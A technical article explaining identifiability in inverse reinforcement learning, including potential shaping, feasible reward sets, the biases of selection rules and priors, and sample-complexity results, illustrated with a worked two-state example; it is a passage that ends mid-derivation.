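# Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning: when several reward functions explain the same demonstrations

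## Background: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that an expert is pursuing from a record of the expert's behaviour. The expert may be a person or a machine. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a task, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, a control theorist who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to derive utility functions from observed choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes, gave three algorithms,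 and described the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. That set is usually large. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it may be infinite and that it always contains the constant rewards, because every behaviour is optimal when the reward is always the same.

### States, actions, rewards and values

A Markov decision process describes a task in which each choice affects what can happen next. It has five parts:

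- the states s, which are the situations the expert can be in;
- the actions a, which are the choices open to it;
- the transition law P(s′|s,a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the expert takes action a in state s;
- the reward R(s,a,s′), the number the expert receives for that step;
- the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much the future counts: a reward t steps away carries the weight γᵗ.

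"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The states, actions and transition law together make up the environment. Many papers let the reward depend only on the state and action. Cao and colleagues observe that this loses no generality in a fixed environment, because an expert who maximises expected reward responds only to the average reward over the possible next states, r(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) | s,a].

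A world with two states, A and B, can illustrate these pieces. The expert has two actions in each state. "Stay" keeps it where it is and "move" takes it to the other state, each with probability 1. The expert receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins and ends in B and 0 for every other step, and γ = 1/2.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, with π(a|s) the probability of taking action a in state s. Its value function gives the total discounted reward that an expert following π can expect from each state:

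V_π(s) = E_π[ R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q-function gives the same total for an expert that takes action a first and follows π from then on:

Q_π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[ V_π(s′) | s,a ]

The best achievable values, V∗ and Q∗, satisfy V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s,a) and Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V∗(s′) | s,a]. In the two-state world, staying in B forever is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so V∗(B) = 2. An expert in A takes one unrewarded step to reach B, so V∗(A) = 1/2 × 2 = 1. The Q-values are Q∗(A,stay) = 0.5, Q∗(A,move) = 1, Q∗(B,stay) = 2 and Q∗(B,move) = 0.5, so the optimal policy is to move from A to B and stay there.

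The Q-value of an action is the sum of its immediate reward and the discounted value of the state it leads to. Behaviour depends on this sum, so an observer who sees an expert move from one state to another cannot tell from that alone whether the expert values the move itself or what comes after it. Cao and colleagues identify this as the basic difficulty of the inverse problem.

### Why the reward is worth having

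Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment can train a model to predict the expert's action from the state, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares this with learning a reward, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has a few example routes to learn from. Learning to turn right at a particular junction gives the robot no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, but if it learns what the good routes have in common, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route. The reward also helps when the learner's body differs from the expert's, since the expert's best actions may then be wrong for the learner.

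The two-state world is a simple example of this. Suppose its two actions swap effects, so that "stay" changes the state and "move" does not. An imitator that copied "move in A, stay in B" and starts in A now remains there forever and earns nothing. An observer who knows that the reward comes from remaining in B can work out the new best policy, which is to choose "stay" in A and "move" in B.

That prediction depends on inferring the right reward. Before the rewiring, an expert that gains 1 from remaining in B behaves the same as one that gains 1 from choosing the action "stay" while in B. Afterwards, the first settles in B, while the second moves back and forth between the states because it must return to B each time to choose "stay" again. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument about predicting the effects of government policy. Econometric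 models describe how people behave under the current rules. People choose that behaviour because it suits them under those rules, so changing the rules changes their behaviour, and the fitted model fails to predict the effects of the change. Similarly, an observer who wants to forecast behaviour in a changed environment needs the expert's actual reward, because another reward that reproduces the old behaviour may give the wrong forecast.

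A second motive is to learn what a person wants so that a machine can help achieve it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what it is. The paper proposes the game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making an autonomous system's aims match those of the people around it. Here the reward itself is of interest, so errors in the robot's estimate of it matter even if the robot has so far acted well.

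### Three models of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer must assume an expert model, which is a rule that turns a reward into behaviour, because behaviour alone cannot reveal both the rule and the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) analyse the three models that follow in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

A perfectly optimal expert takes only actions with the highest Q-value:

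π(a|s) > 0 only if Q∗(s,a) = V∗(s)

If several actions tie, the expert may choose among them in any way.

A Boltzmann-rational expert usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and takes them less often the more they cost:

π(a|s) = exp(β[Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s)]) / Σ_b exp(β[Q∗(s,b) − V∗(s)])

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called the softmax. Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s) is the optimal advantage of the action, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The number β > 0 controls how strongly the expert favours better actions. The expert chooses almost at random when β is very small and almost optimally when β is very large.

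An entropy-regularised expert has randomness built into its objective. At each step it receives, on top of the reward, a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The entropy is zero when the expert is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The best total of reward and bonus that the expert can expect from a state is the soft value function V_λ, and the soft Q-function Q_λ is its counterpart for a given first action:

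Q_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[ V_λ(s′) | s,a ]

V_λ(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q_λ(s,b)/λ)

The policy that achieves this total is again a softmax, now over the soft Q-function:

π(a|s) = exp([Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s)]/λ)

Cao and colleagues use this model because it makes the inverse problem better behaved. A perfectly optimal expert jumps from one action to another as the reward changes, whereas the entropy-regularised policy varies smoothly and gives every action some probability. As λ shrinks to zero, the expert becomes perfectly optimal.

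The two softmax models look nearly alike, with β playing the part of 1/λ, but they differ in what the expert assumes about its own future. A Boltzmann-rational expert scores each action as if all its later choices will be perfect, and then chooses imperfectly again at the next step. An entropy-regularised expert's scores already include the randomness of its later choices and the bonus for it. Even with the same reward in the two-state world, the resulting frequencies differ:

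| Expert model | Probability of "move" in A | Probability of "stay" in B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Entropy-regularised, λ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The entropy-regularised expert has slightly less incentive to leave A because it can collect the bonus in both states. Its soft values are about 1.76 in A and 2.46 in B, a gap of 0.70, compared with a gap of 1 between V∗(A) and V∗(B).

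An expert's mistakes can reveal the size of the reward. The perfectly optimal expert always leaves A, whether remaining in B earns 0.01 or 100, so its behaviour doesn't show how large the reward is. The Boltzmann-rational expert leaves A with probability 0.62 if the reward is 1 and 0.73 if it is 2, so an observer can infer the size of the reward from how often the expert leaves. The observer must know β to do this, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward.

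### What more data can settle

One obstacle to inferring a reward from real behaviour is statistical error, because the observer has to estimate the expert's policy from a finite number of choices. The simplest estimate is the fraction of visits to each state in which the expert took each action. Cao and colleagues show that for an entropy-regularised expert these fractions converge to the true policy if every state can be reached from every other. The expert then tries every action in every state repeatedly, so the observer can also learn the transition law from the same record. In the two-state world, the estimate of the entropy-regularised expert's probability of moving from A has a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 independent observations in A, and about 0.005 after 10,000.

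A perfectly optimal expert reveals less about the transitions. Starting from A, it moves once and stays in B forever, so the observer never sees what "stay" does in A or what "move" does in B, and has to get the transition law from another source.

The other obstacle is non-identifiability. If two rewards lead the expert to exactly the same policy, no amount of data of the same kind can distinguish them. Researchers studying identifiability therefore set statistical error aside by assuming that the observer knows the policy perfectly, and ask what can then be inferred about the reward.

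Skalse and colleagues make this precise with a function f that maps a reward R to the data it would produce, here the expert's policy in a given environment under a given expert model. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This is an equivalence relation, so it divides all rewards into non-overlapping groups. An observer who knows the policy perfectly can identify the group that contains the true reward, but learns nothing about which member of the group it is. The members of that group are the compatible rewards.

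The observer can't expect to narrow the group to a single reward, because adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and gives the expert no reason to choose differently. Cao and colleagues point out that to determine c, the observer would need to see a reward or a value directly in at least one state. The definition of identifiability therefore needs a second equivalence relation, R₁ ≈ R₂, which states the differences that the observer is willing to ignore. The reward is identifiable up to ≈ if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies R₁ ≈ R₂. The usual choice is to count two rewards as equivalent when they differ by a constant. An observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment could choose a looser relation that counts any two rewards with the same optimal policies as equivalent.

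### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward are far less trivial than adding a constant and still leave no trace in behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known family in 1999, for a different purpose: they wanted to give a learning agent extra rewards as hints without changing which behaviour is best. Skalse and colleagues state the construction as follows. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

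R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The expert gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms, each with its discount, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. After n steps only two terms are left:

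γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, and since γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. (In a task that ends, the term need not vanish, but setting Φ to zero at terminal states, as Skalse and colleagues do, removes it.) Shaping therefore only subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return. The expert cannot change its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

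Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards sum to zero around any loop of states, so an agent cannot gain from them by going in circles.

The shaping terms cancel under any transition law, so shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They no longer cancel if the expert's discount factor differs from the γ in the shaping formula.

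Changing the reward to R′ does not alter the softmax experts' behaviour either. Under R′, every Q-value in a state s falls by Φ(s), so the differences between actions in that state stay the same, and a softmax depends only on those differences. For the entropy-regularised expert, the entropy bonus is also unchanged, because it depends on the policy and not on the reward.

In the two-state world, two choices of potential give these rewards:

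| Step | Original reward | Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 | Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

The last column uses the optimal value function as the potential. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that this choice makes the new optimal value zero in every state. An expert with that reward gains nothing from being in B. It loses reward only when it takes the worse of its two actions, and it never has to look ahead. The two shaped rewards differ by a constant 0.5 at every step. The original reward differs from both by more than a constant, but all three rewards produce the same policy under each of the three expert models. Demonstrations in this world therefore do not identify the reward, even up to a constant.

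## Perfectly optimal experts: the set of compatible rewards and how algorithms choose from it

When a perfectly optimal expert takes an action, the observer learns that no other action in that state has a higher Q-value. The observer does not learn how much worse the other actions are, or even whether they are worse, since the expert may choose any action in a tie. Each observed choice therefore gives only inequalities between Q-values, not equations. Cao and colleagues conclude that such data establish very little about the reward.

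They describe how to make almost any behaviour look optimal by assigning, in each state, a positive reward to the action the expert took and zero to the others. They let the positive reward differ between states, but the method is guaranteed to work only if it is the same in every state. In the two-state world, an expert that received 100 for leaving A and 0.01 for staying in B would do better to move back and forth than to stay in B. With equal rewards, the expert gets the most it can at every step, so its behaviour is optimal.

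### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards are compatible when the reward depends only on the state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive their condition from the definition of optimality. Let R be the column of state rewards, where R(s) is the reward received on each step that begins in s. Let P_a be the matrix whose row s holds the probabilities of the next state if the expert takes action a in s. Let P_a* be the matrix whose row s holds these probabilities for the action the expert actually takes in s.

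The value of the expert's policy is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V = R + γP_a*V, so V = (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_a* + γ²P_a*² + …, whose entries are the expert's discounted visit counts for each state.

The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. For every action a and in every state, this requires

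R + γP_a*V ≥ R + γP_aV

R appears on both sides because a state's reward is the same whatever the expert does there. Cancelling it, dividing by γ and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

In words, the expert's action must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those from any other action.

The condition answers, for Markov decision processes, the question that Kalman had asked about linear controllers.

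The condition is easy to solve in the two-state world for an expert that goes to B and stays there. With γ = 1/2, the expert's values are V(A) = r(A) + r(B) and V(B) = 2r(B). In A, the expert moves to B when it could have stayed, so V(B) ≥ V(A). In B, it stays when it could have moved to A, which gives the same inequality again. Substituting the values leaves

r(B) ≥ r(A)

A state-only reward fits the behaviour exactly when it satisfies this inequality. The observer learns which state the expert likes at least as much as the other, but not how large any difference is.

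The rewards that satisfy the condition form a convex cone, meaning that the sum of any two of them and any non-negative multiple of one also satisfy it. This holds because R enters each inequality linearly and the right-hand side is zero. In the two-state world, the cone is the half-plane on and above the line r(B) = r(A). Every such cone contains the zero reward, which makes all behaviour optimal. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, cite this trivial solution as the reason the problem needs a further rule for selecting a reward.

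Replacing ≥ with > for the actions the expert did not take would rule out the zero reward and other constant rewards. This would assume that the expert's policy is the only optimal one, and it would still allow rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

### Rules for picking one reward

Most algorithms return a single reward, so they need a secondary objective to choose among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers choose different objectives for different applications. Each objective adds an assumption that cannot be tested against the demonstrations.

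Ng and Russell's own proposal is a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. It selects the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. In the version that Brown University teaches, the objective is the value the expert would lose by deviating, summed over all states and alternative actions. Scaling up the reward increases this sum without limit, so the programme also needs a bound on the size of each state's reward. An optional penalty on the total size of the rewards favours solutions in which most states have zero reward.

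In the two-state world, the sum is 2(r(B) − r(A)). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the programme returns r(A) = −1 and r(B) = 1. With a penalty of c for each unit of reward, it returns the same answer while c is below 2 and jumps to the zero reward above that. The user chooses the bound and the penalty. The objective adds the assumption that the expert's choices were as clear-cut as the bound allows, so an expert that was nearly indifferent between A and B looks as decided as one with a strong preference.

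Maximum-margin methods apply the same idea to whole policies. They fix the size of the reward and choose the one that gives the expert the widest margin over the policy with the next-highest return. If the expert starts in A, its margin over a policy that stays in A forever is r(B) − r(A). Its margin over a policy that shuttles between the states is a third of that, so the shuttling policy is the one that matters. If the squares of the two rewards must sum to 1, the margin is widest when r(A) = −0.71 and r(B) = 0.71. Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstrations, so it also has to assume a measure of how different two behaviours are.

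Methods for larger problems usually add another assumption. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the considerations a driver trades off. The observer then only has to find the weights. This restricts the cone to rewards the features can express, which may not include the true reward. Qiao and Beling object that the results depend strongly on which features the modeller chose.

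Bayesian methods replace the secondary objective with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that the observer sets before seeing any behaviour. For a perfectly optimal expert, Qiao and Beling give the observed actions a probability of 1 under any reward that makes them optimal and 0 under any other. Bayes' rule then removes everything outside the cone and leaves the prior's proportions inside it unchanged. For two compatible rewards R₁ and R₂,

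p(R₁ | behaviour) / p(R₂ | behaviour) = p(R₁) / p(R₂)

If the observer thought R₁ twice as likely as R₂ at the start, it will still think so after a million demonstrations.

Qiao and Beling use a Gaussian prior and select the most probable reward in the cone, which they find by minimising a quadratic function. This can return the degenerate solution. If the prior is centred on zero, the method selects the zero reward, because zero is the prior's most probable reward and lies in the cone. If the observer initially expected A to be the better state, with r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, and gave both guesses equal and independent uncertainty, the nearest point of the cone is r(A) = r(B) = 0.5, which gives the expert no reason to go to B.

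Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. They modelled a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose mistakes also provide information about the size of the reward. Potential shaping still does not change this expert's behaviour, so the choice between a reward and its shaped versions depends only on the prior.

| Rule | What the user supplies | r(A) | r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
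| Linear programme | Rewards between −1 and 1, small penalty | −1 | 1 |
| Linear programme | Rewards between −1 and 1, large penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum margin | Squared rewards sum to 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Most probable reward | Gaussian prior centred on zero | 0 | 0 |
| Most probable reward | Gaussian prior centred on r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward | Uniform prior between −1 and 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

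The disagreements in this table matter less than they seem to, because there are only two states. Any two state-only rewards with r(B) > r(A) differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, so they lead to the same optimal behaviour in any environment with the same two states. Each rule in the table selects either a reward with r(B) > r(A) or a constant reward.

Suppose that the expert can go from any of the states A, B and C to any other in one step, and that it always goes to B. Ng and Russell's condition requires r(B) ≥ r(A) and r(B) ≥ r(C), but doesn't determine whether A or C has the higher reward. An observer would need to know this to predict where the expert will go if B later closes. The linear programme without a penalty gives A and C a reward of −1 each, and averaging over a uniform prior also gives them equal rewards. Both rules therefore predict that the expert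 is indifferent between A and C, although the demonstrations contain no evidence of this.

### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

A uniform prior over rewards can favour one policy over another before the observer has seen any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir had proposed giving equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that in some environments, the rewards that make one policy optimal fill a larger share of this set than the rewards that make another policy optimal, so the prior gives the first policy a higher probability of being optimal.

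The two-state world is one of those environments. If the reward depends on both state and action, it has four entries. When each entry is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, integrating over the possible rewards shows that staying put in both states is optimal with probability 5/36, or about 14%. Each of the other three deterministic policies is optimal with probability 31/108, or about 29%. An observer with this "uninformative" prior would therefore consider an expert that stays put about half as likely as one that goes to B and settles there.

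### Returning the whole set

Instead of picking one reward, an algorithm can return all the compatible rewards and leave the choice to whoever uses them. Papers on this approach call them the feasible reward set. Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli gave an explicit formula for the set in 2021, and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to tasks with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted setting, a reward is compatible with a perfectly optimal expert if and only if it has the form

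r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a] − L(s,a)

for some function V of the state and some function L that is zero for the actions the expert takes and at least zero for the others. V turns out to be the optimal value function, and L(s,a) is what the expert would lose by taking a once and then returning to its policy. (In the version for a fixed number of steps, each function also depends on the step and there is no γ. Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the expected next value, where the Bellman equation needs a minus.)

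The original reward in the two-state world, which is 1 for staying in B, has V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2. Its losses are 0.5 for staying in A and 1.5 for moving out of B. Changing V while holding L fixed has the same effect as potential shaping, which cannot change L. Raising the loss for moving out of B from 1.5 to 1,000 makes that mistake far worse but doesn't change how an expert that never makes mistakes behaves.

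Demonstrations from a deterministic expert reveal little about the reward. With S states and A actions, the reward has S × A entries. V contributes S numbers that can take any value, and L contributes one non-negative number for each of the S × (A − 1) actions that the expert does not take. These also total S × A, and the demonstrations fix none of them, requiring only that the numbers in L be non-negative.

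### What it costs to estimate the set

In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition law and the expert's policy, then use these estimates to compute the set of compatible rewards. An example from Lindner and colleagues shows why the transition law matters. An expert advises an agent to take the path to a carrot, even though another path leads to treasure. The expert may prefer carrots, or prefer treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. The observer has to learn what the paths are like before the advice is informative.

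In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) measure the error of an estimated set of rewards by its Hausdorff distance from the true set. The gap between two rewards is their largest difference for any state, action and step. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any reward in either set and the closest reward in the other. Lindner and colleagues use a related criterion and compare its two halves to recall and precision. The estimated set should miss no possible reward (recall), and it should contain no reward far from every possible one (precision).

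Metelli and colleagues let the observer query any state and action as often as it likes, receiving a next state and an expert action each time. For a task with H steps, they prove that in the hardest environments any method needs on the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

queries to bring the distance below ε with probability 1 − δ. Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the transition law is the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

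Part of the proof uses environments in which one of the actions the expert does not take is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a particular state. The observer must identify that action because the compatible rewards depend on it, and halving the difference in probability quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it. With the constants in the theorem, the minimum is about 117,000 queries for 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32.

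Earlier results used weaker measures of error, so their bounds are not directly comparable:

| Work | How the observer gathers data | What must be accurate to within ε | Sufficient samples, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and co-authors, 2021 | Queries any state and action | Optimal Q-values, for one reference reward from each set | γ²SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2022 | Queries any state and action, or explores from a starting state | Q-values at the starting state | H⁵SA/ε² |
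| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Queries any state, action and step | Every entry of every reward in the set | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |

Lindner and colleagues' main contribution is to drop the assumption that the observer can query any state at will. Their algorithm, AceIRL, plans its exploration to reach the parts of the environment where uncertainty about the reward matters most. In the worst case, it needs no more samples than uniform querying. They measure accuracy by Q-values at the start because reward errors do little harm in states the agent can rarely reach.

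All these bounds measure how much data is needed to locate the set's boundary. Shrinking the set requires a different kind of evidence, such as the same expert's behaviour in other environments.

Restricting the rewards can also make the boundary of the compatible set unstable. Metelli and colleagues show that a small error in the transition law moves the set only slightly when rewards are unrestricted, but can move it a lot when rewards depend only on the state. In their example, the expert's action leads to one state with probability just above 1/2 and otherwise to a second state, while the alternative action leads to each with probability 1/2. The expert must therefore value the first state at least as much as the second. If the observer's estimate of the probability falls just below 1/2, the inferred preference reverses. The true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, on a reward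 scale from −1 to 1, however small the error.

The problem is harder with only a fixed record of the expert's behaviour, because a perfectly optimal expert never shows what the other actions do. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore replaces the set of compatible rewards with two targets, a smaller set inside it and a larger set around it. The smaller set contains the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour whatever the untried actions might do, and the larger set contains those that explain it for at least one possible effect of those actions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that these are the tightest such sets learnable from the record.

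In the two-state world, suppose the observer sees the expert move from A to B and stay there, and knows nothing else about the actions. The smaller set consists of the state-only rewards with r(B) ≥ r(A), which fit whatever the untried actions do. The larger set contains every state-only reward, because the untried actions might also lead to B, in which case the expert never had a real choice.

### Choosing a representative for a new environment

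Returning the whole set of compatible rewards only postpones the choice if someone has to act on the result. Lazzati and Metelli consider an observer who knows the set and has to choose a policy for a new environment, perhaps with added constraints. They sort existing methods by how they handle regret, the true reward lost by following a policy chosen for a different reward.

Many methods take any compatible reward and plan with it, which works if that reward is the right one. A more cautious method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the set. Lazzati and Metelli object that this policy can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. The policy also depends on how the user bounds the set, since without a bound the worst-case regret is infinite.

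They recommend minimising the average regret instead. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The observer can therefore plan with this average reward, which they call the centroid.

To avoid the bias of the uniform prior, they spread the weight evenly over rewards whose values and losses, rather than whose entries, stay within fixed limits. They adjust the limits so that every deterministic policy gets the same total weight. The average then follows from the formula for the set. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero, and the shaping terms vanish with it. L averages to the same positive number for every action that the expert passes over. After rescaling, the centroid in the states that the expert visits is simply

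r(s,a) = 1 if the expert takes a in s, and 0 otherwise

The centroid is the equal-reward version of Cao and colleagues' recipe. It can be estimated from few demonstrations because it does not depend on the transition law. If the expert visits 20 states, each in at least a tenth of its demonstrations, about 60 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability, provided that each demonstration has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

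Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. But in a new environment, the centroid still rewards the expert's actions, regardless of their effects. In the two-state world, it assigns a reward of 1 to "move" in A and "stay" in B. When the two actions swap effects, an agent that plans with this reward gets stuck in A, just as the imitator did.

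Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. Their expert moves right for a few steps on a 10 × 10 grid and then stops. They used the centroid of the rewards compatible with this behavior to plan on a grid where each arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policy was close to one designed to replay the expert's actions as faithfully as possible. The prior gives equal weight to every policy in the original environment, and averaging over it removes any information about what the actions were for. An observer who believes experts care about outcomes rather than actions has to build that belief into the prior.

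### When no demonstrator is optimal

All of this assumes an optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) relax that assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* but still work with a set of compatible rewards. They consider several demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε_k on how far its return falls short of the best possible.

Write d_k(s,a) for demonstrator k's occupancy, the share of its discounted time that it spends taking action a in state s. Its return under a reward r is then the sum of r(s,a)d_k(s,a), which they write as r·d_k. A reward is compatible with this demonstrator if

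max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k

where the maximum runs over the occupancies of all policies. The joint set contains the rewards that satisfy this for every demonstrator. With ε_k = 0 it reduces to the condition for a perfectly optimal expert. In the two-state world with state-only rewards, a demonstrator that starts in A, goes to B and stays there gives r(A) − r(B) ≤ 2ε_k, so a small preference for A is now possible.

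Such a limit is meaningless unless the scale of the reward is fixed, because any reward would satisfy it if shrunk far enough. Kim and colleagues therefore require the entries of the reward to be non-negative and to sum to 1. This rules out the zero reward but still allows a constant reward.

Adding a demonstrator can remove rewards from the joint set but cannot add any. It is certain to remove some if the new demonstrator spends a large enough share of its time, relative to its declared limit, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator tried. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, a declared limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004 guarantees that some rewards are removed.

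Kim and colleagues also prove two results about recovering the rewards that make an unseen optimal policy optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy. The second requires that, for every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator with an accurate limit would violate that limit if the reward were true. No demonstrator has to be close to the optimal policy for this second result. Demonstrations from several people who are each good at a different part of a task can therefore provide more information about the reward than demonstrations from any one of them.

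The joint set still contains rewards that do not distinguish good behaviour from bad, so Kim and colleagues add a selection rule. They take a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators, and choose the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's. This gap is a margin against one policy instead of against all the alternatives. When no natural baseline exists, they suggest a policy that chooses actions at random.

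They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to agents that know how to use them. They compared it with a maximum-entropy estimator, which pools the demonstrations and tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did most often. The score is the shortfall of the optimal policy under the recovered reward, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 |
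|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Joint set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Joint set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The lower half of the table is more striking, because none of the demonstrators there performs well, yet the joint set still leads to a reward under which the truly optimal policy is nearly the best. However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, since every policy is optimal under it. The comparison is informative only because the selection rule disfavors rewards that give the demonstrators and the baseline similar values.

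Their experiment with a language model does not have this weakness. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made faulty calls to the other four. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these demonstrations to score responses, and measured how often it rated the correct response above one with at most one mistake. A constant reward would score 50%. Their method's accuracy rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five, while the maximum-entropy estimator averaged 32.3%.

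This approach depends heavily on the declared limits ε_k, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that observers often will not know the right values. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. In the grid experiment, they set every limit to 0.1.

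## Experts who choose with some randomness: one free number per state

A perfectly optimal expert never shows how much worse its rejected actions are. An expert that chooses with some randomness does, through how often it takes each one, and for an entropy-regularised expert the relationship is exact. Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions a and b in the same state cancels the soft value of that state, and taking logarithms leaves

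λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = Q_λ(s,a) − Q_λ(s,b)

In the two-state world, with a reward of 1 for remaining in B and λ = 1, the expert moves out of A with probability 0.586 and stays with probability 0.414. The logarithm of 0.586/0.414 is 0.35, so moving is worth 0.35 more to this expert than staying. In B, by the same calculation, staying is worth 1.35 more than moving. A perfectly optimal expert's behaviour would show only that neither difference is negative.

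Much of this extra information comes from the expert's worse choices, which may be rare. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time, 10,000 observations in that state include it about 100 times, so the estimate of log π(a|s) has a standard error of about 0.1. For an action that the expert takes half the time, the standard error is 0.01. When λ is very small, the expert hardly ever takes an inferior action, and an observer with limited data learns little more than inequalities.

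Even an observer who knows the probabilities perfectly can use them to compare actions only within a state. The probabilities in A sum to 1 whether A is a good state or a terrible one, so the observer can't tell from them how A compares with B.

### The set of compatible rewards

Solving the softmax formula for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[V_λ(s′) | s,a] + V_λ(s)

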